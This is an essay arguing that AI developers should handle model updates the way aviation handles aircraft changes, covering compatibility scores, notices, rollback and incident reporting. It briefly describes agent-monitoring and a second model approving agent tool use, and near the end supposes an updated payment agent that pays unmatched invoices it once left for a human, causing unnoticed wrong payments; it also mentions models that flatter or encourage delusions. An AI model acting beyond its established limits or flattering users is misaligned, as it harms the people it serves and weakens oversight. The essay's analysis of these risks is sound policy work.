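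Most such notices describe the interface. OpenAI listed the settings that GPT-6 Astra no longer accepts, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* explains which message formats programmers must change. Programmers need these lists because their software may otherwise stop working, but the lists leave out how the new models' answers differ. In *Impact of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite GA on existing Gemini 2.5 Flash*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer asked whether a new model's name could go into an app "without changing my underlying prompt logic", which none of these lists could answer.

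Developers publish average improvements, but these can hide new mistakes. According to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, GPT-5.5 Instant produced about 52% fewer hallucinations, or invented facts, in OpenAI's internal tests on sensitive requests in fields such as medicine and law. If the old model had got 100 of 1,000 such questions wrong, the new one would get 48 wrong. Compatibility, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right, is 100% if all 48 are among the old mistakes. If none of them are, it is 852 ÷ 900, or about 95%, and 48 people who had received a right answer would now get a wrong one. The published figure would be 52% in both cases. A developer that still has both versions could publish the compatibility score with little extra work.

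The best evidence for showing users the differences is the grid experiment by Solomon and colleagues, in which the most revealing example helped people most. The experiment used a simple agent with a known score, so it supports showing differences in general more than any particular format.

For aircraft, the regulator's board can put pilots through the proposed training and see whether they cope. With AI, customers have to do this testing. OpenAI tells them to run representative requests on both models and compare the results before switching, and Anthropic gives similar advice. OpenAI's own tool for such tests becomes unavailable on 30 November 2026, and the company is sending customers to Promptfoo instead.

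A company with thousands of saved requests can test a replacement model well, but it may still have no alternative if the replacement fails. In a post under *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer claimed that a replacement invented facts 90% of the time on a task that a retired Gemini model had handled reliably. The developer cited thousands of logs but published none, and a single complaint can't show how common the problem is.

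Testing by the developer has limits too, as both Claude episodes showed. Research on six updates to openly available models found no dependable way to predict which answers would go wrong. A developer therefore needs examples of what people rely on, but privacy rules restrict its access to their conversations. It could ask volunteers to donate questions whose answers they had checked. The collection would over-represent careful users, but an incompatible update harms those users most.

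### Notice of any system that acts without a command

Since 2020, US law has required aircraft manuals to describe systems that can move the controls without a pilot's order. Chatbots have several rough equivalents, including the router that switches models in mid-conversation and the monitoring that OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring checks an AI agent's work for signs that it is acting against its instructions or its user's interests. OpenAI told programmers that these checks can stop a conversation for review, so a programmer whose agent halts halfway through a job can consider them as a possible cause. The Lion Air captain had not been told about the system that was moving his aircraft's controls.

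OpenAI's notice appears in the release notes for programmers, so someone using a product built on the model may never see it. Advance notice also doesn't tell users when the system has acted. A small label on each answer naming the model that produced it would be the simplest equivalent of a cockpit mode display, although pilots often overlooked those displays.

### Practice before reliance

Users of a model have no simulator, but they could practise by running the old and new versions side by side while still relying on the old one for real work. Programmers can do this during the notice period, and app users sometimes can too. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1, it kept the GPT-5 models in a menu for three months, according to *OpenAI says the brand-new GPT-5.1 is 'warmer' and has more 'personality' options*.

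The evidence that practice matters comes from other fields, and it is more about keeping a skill than learning to use a new version. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at a manual approach better than total flight experience did. US regulators have acted on the same idea by requiring airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

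A person who has stopped doing a task can't easily tell whether an updated model does it worse. Gan and Gan illustrate the danger with a calculation about an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much human practice to pay for. With the best checker, the organisation finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because it has let practice lapse. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures depend on the calculation's assumptions and do not come from a real workplace.

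In the same calculation, people who accept false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5% can find 50.6% of errors at the moment of failure instead of 21.5%. A short period of extra checking after an update might therefore make up for some lost skill, though people would also reject more good answers.

### A way back

Airlines could restore the A320's earlier software because an approved version still existed. AI developers can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but their customers can do so only while the developer keeps that version running. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, an option that suits large companies.

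Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges the drawbacks. Customers who value a retired model have to switch to another, and researchers can no longer compare it with later ones, as Chen and his colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' parameters and hopes to make old models publicly available again.

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users settings for warmth, enthusiasm and style in place of old models. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* notes that every extra model requires more support, testing and safety monitoring. The settings may bring back a tone that someone misses, but they can't bring back the old model's particular pattern of right and wrong answers, which experienced users have learned.

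Aviation precedent does not support giving users an unlimited right to keep an old AI model. US airlines may not fly the MAX with its original MCAS, however familiar it is. If a developer replaces a model because it encouraged delusions, keeping it available would preserve the fault. The A320 precedent supports a narrower practice of keeping the last good version ready until the new one has proved reliable in ordinary use.

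### Confidential reports of surprises

Pilots can report mistakes and surprises to a database that NASA runs. NASA removes names before publishing reports, and the US regulator often waives penalties for honest errors. Users of AI models mostly complain to the developer or in public. Such complaints work, as the Claude Code case showed, but outsiders can't count them or compare companies.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports from the public. Large developers must also give their staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Teachers have no comparable channel for reporting a much less serious problem, such as a marking assistant that suddenly gives higher marks.

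A shared database for ordinary surprises would be cheap to start. Each report would need the product, its version, the date, what the user asked and what had happened on earlier occasions. Trippe and Mauro's categories do not include the version, and app users often cannot see it. But conversations with chatbots can be very private, and removing a user's name does not always hide who wrote them.

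### Can anyone list what training changed?

Critics of the analogy can point out that writing a differences table requires knowing the differences. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that older hazard analysis methods suit systems whose behaviour is mostly fixed and whose objectives engineers have programmed. AI models meet neither condition, so a developer that retrains one has no list of altered rules to publish.

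Barrett and colleagues recommend starting from the losses people want to prevent and working back to the actions that could cause them. A developer could apply this method to updates. For example, it could test whether the new version still tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance, and publish the result, without having to describe every change in medical answers.

Readers of an incomplete list of changes may wrongly assume that anything missing has stayed the same. Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX had good reason to make that assumption about MCAS. To avoid this, an AI developer would have to state what it tested and warn that other behaviour may have changed. This is less than aviation demands, but much more than a one-sentence announcement that calls a model the world's most advanced.

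### Users are many and untrained, and they ignore notices

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in May 2026, according to heise online, which is too many to train in simulators as airlines train pilots. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue that the simplicity of a chat window hides complexity and moves the work of handling it to specialists inside organisations.

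Those specialists could do part of an airline's job. A hospital or law firm can test an update, warn its staff about the differences and delay the switch if necessary. Programmers who build products on a model can do the same for their customers. People using a chatbot at home have nobody to do this for them, so the developer's testing and caution matter more to them than any notice. The developer also needs to be careful because there are so many of these users. An update that gives a harmful answer to one weekly user in 100,000 would affect 9,000 people a week.

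Notices often fail. Most Claude Code users left the lower effort setting in place after Anthropic explained it inside the product. Emails can confuse even professionals, such as the developer who asked about Gemini 2.5 Flash after receiving a message about a different model's retirement. A forum copy of an OpenAI email, *Deprecation notice*, includes a correction that removes a model from the list of deprecated models.

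Frequent updates make this worse. OpenAI updated the model behind chat-latest four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026, about once every seven weeks. Few people would read a full account of the differences each time, and those who did might eventually stop. Airline crews likewise stopped calling out every mode change when they were busy.

The FAA assigns Level A to changes that a pilot can easily pick up or safely miss, and AI developers could use the same test to decide how much notice a change needs. By that test, a change to a chatbot's use of bullet points needs one line in the release notes. A change in how it handles drug doses needs more than a notice, such as a warning beside the affected answer or a delay until the developer has tested the change with patients and pharmacists. Developers can also notify only the users affected, as OpenAI did when it addressed customers who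 send images.

### Disclosure and abuse

Unlike Boeing with MCAS, an AI developer can sometimes claim that describing a system would help criminals. If it publishes the exact words that trigger a safety filter, people who want help making a weapon will avoid them. This is a good reason to keep the trigger words secret, but a weak one for hiding that the filter exists. OpenAI told programmers that its monitoring could stop a conversation, but did not explain how to evade it.

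This reason for secrecy applies to few updates. Nobody gains a dangerous ability from learning that a model has become more flattering, writes shorter code comments or now sends some messages to a different model. Keeping such changes secret mainly protects the developer from complaints.

### When a mistake is hard to undo

The best argument against copying aviation's rules closely is that most wrong answers from a chatbot do no lasting damage. A person reads the text first and can ask again, check elsewhere or discard it, whereas the crew of an aircraft that pitches down near the ground has only seconds to respond. Simulator rules and emergency directives would be out of proportion to a badly written email. But this argument assumes that people notice the error, and those who ask about an illness or a lease often don't.

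It weakens when the AI acts by itself. In September and October 2026, OpenAI gave programmers agents that could use a web browser, run scheduled tasks and, with the programmer's permission, plan their own follow-up work. It also added an option to have a second model approve or refuse an agent's requests to use its tools. With that option on, OpenAI can update both the agent and the model that checks it.

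Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers overnight. For a year, the agent has left invoices without an order number for the bookkeeper to check. A new version instead finds the likeliest order and pays the invoice, and it picks the right order nine times in ten. If the firm gets 20 such invoices a week, it now makes about two wrong payments a week. The bookkeeper finds no invoices waiting each morning and assumes there were no problems with any of them.

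A release note reporting better handling of incomplete documents would be accurate, but she would have no reason to connect it with her tray. The firm could recover some of the money, but perhaps not a payment to a fraudster. This update fails the FAA's test for a bulletin because harm follows if the customer never reads the note. The firm would be safer if the new version of the agent had to ask permission before making any kind of payment that the old version had always left alone.
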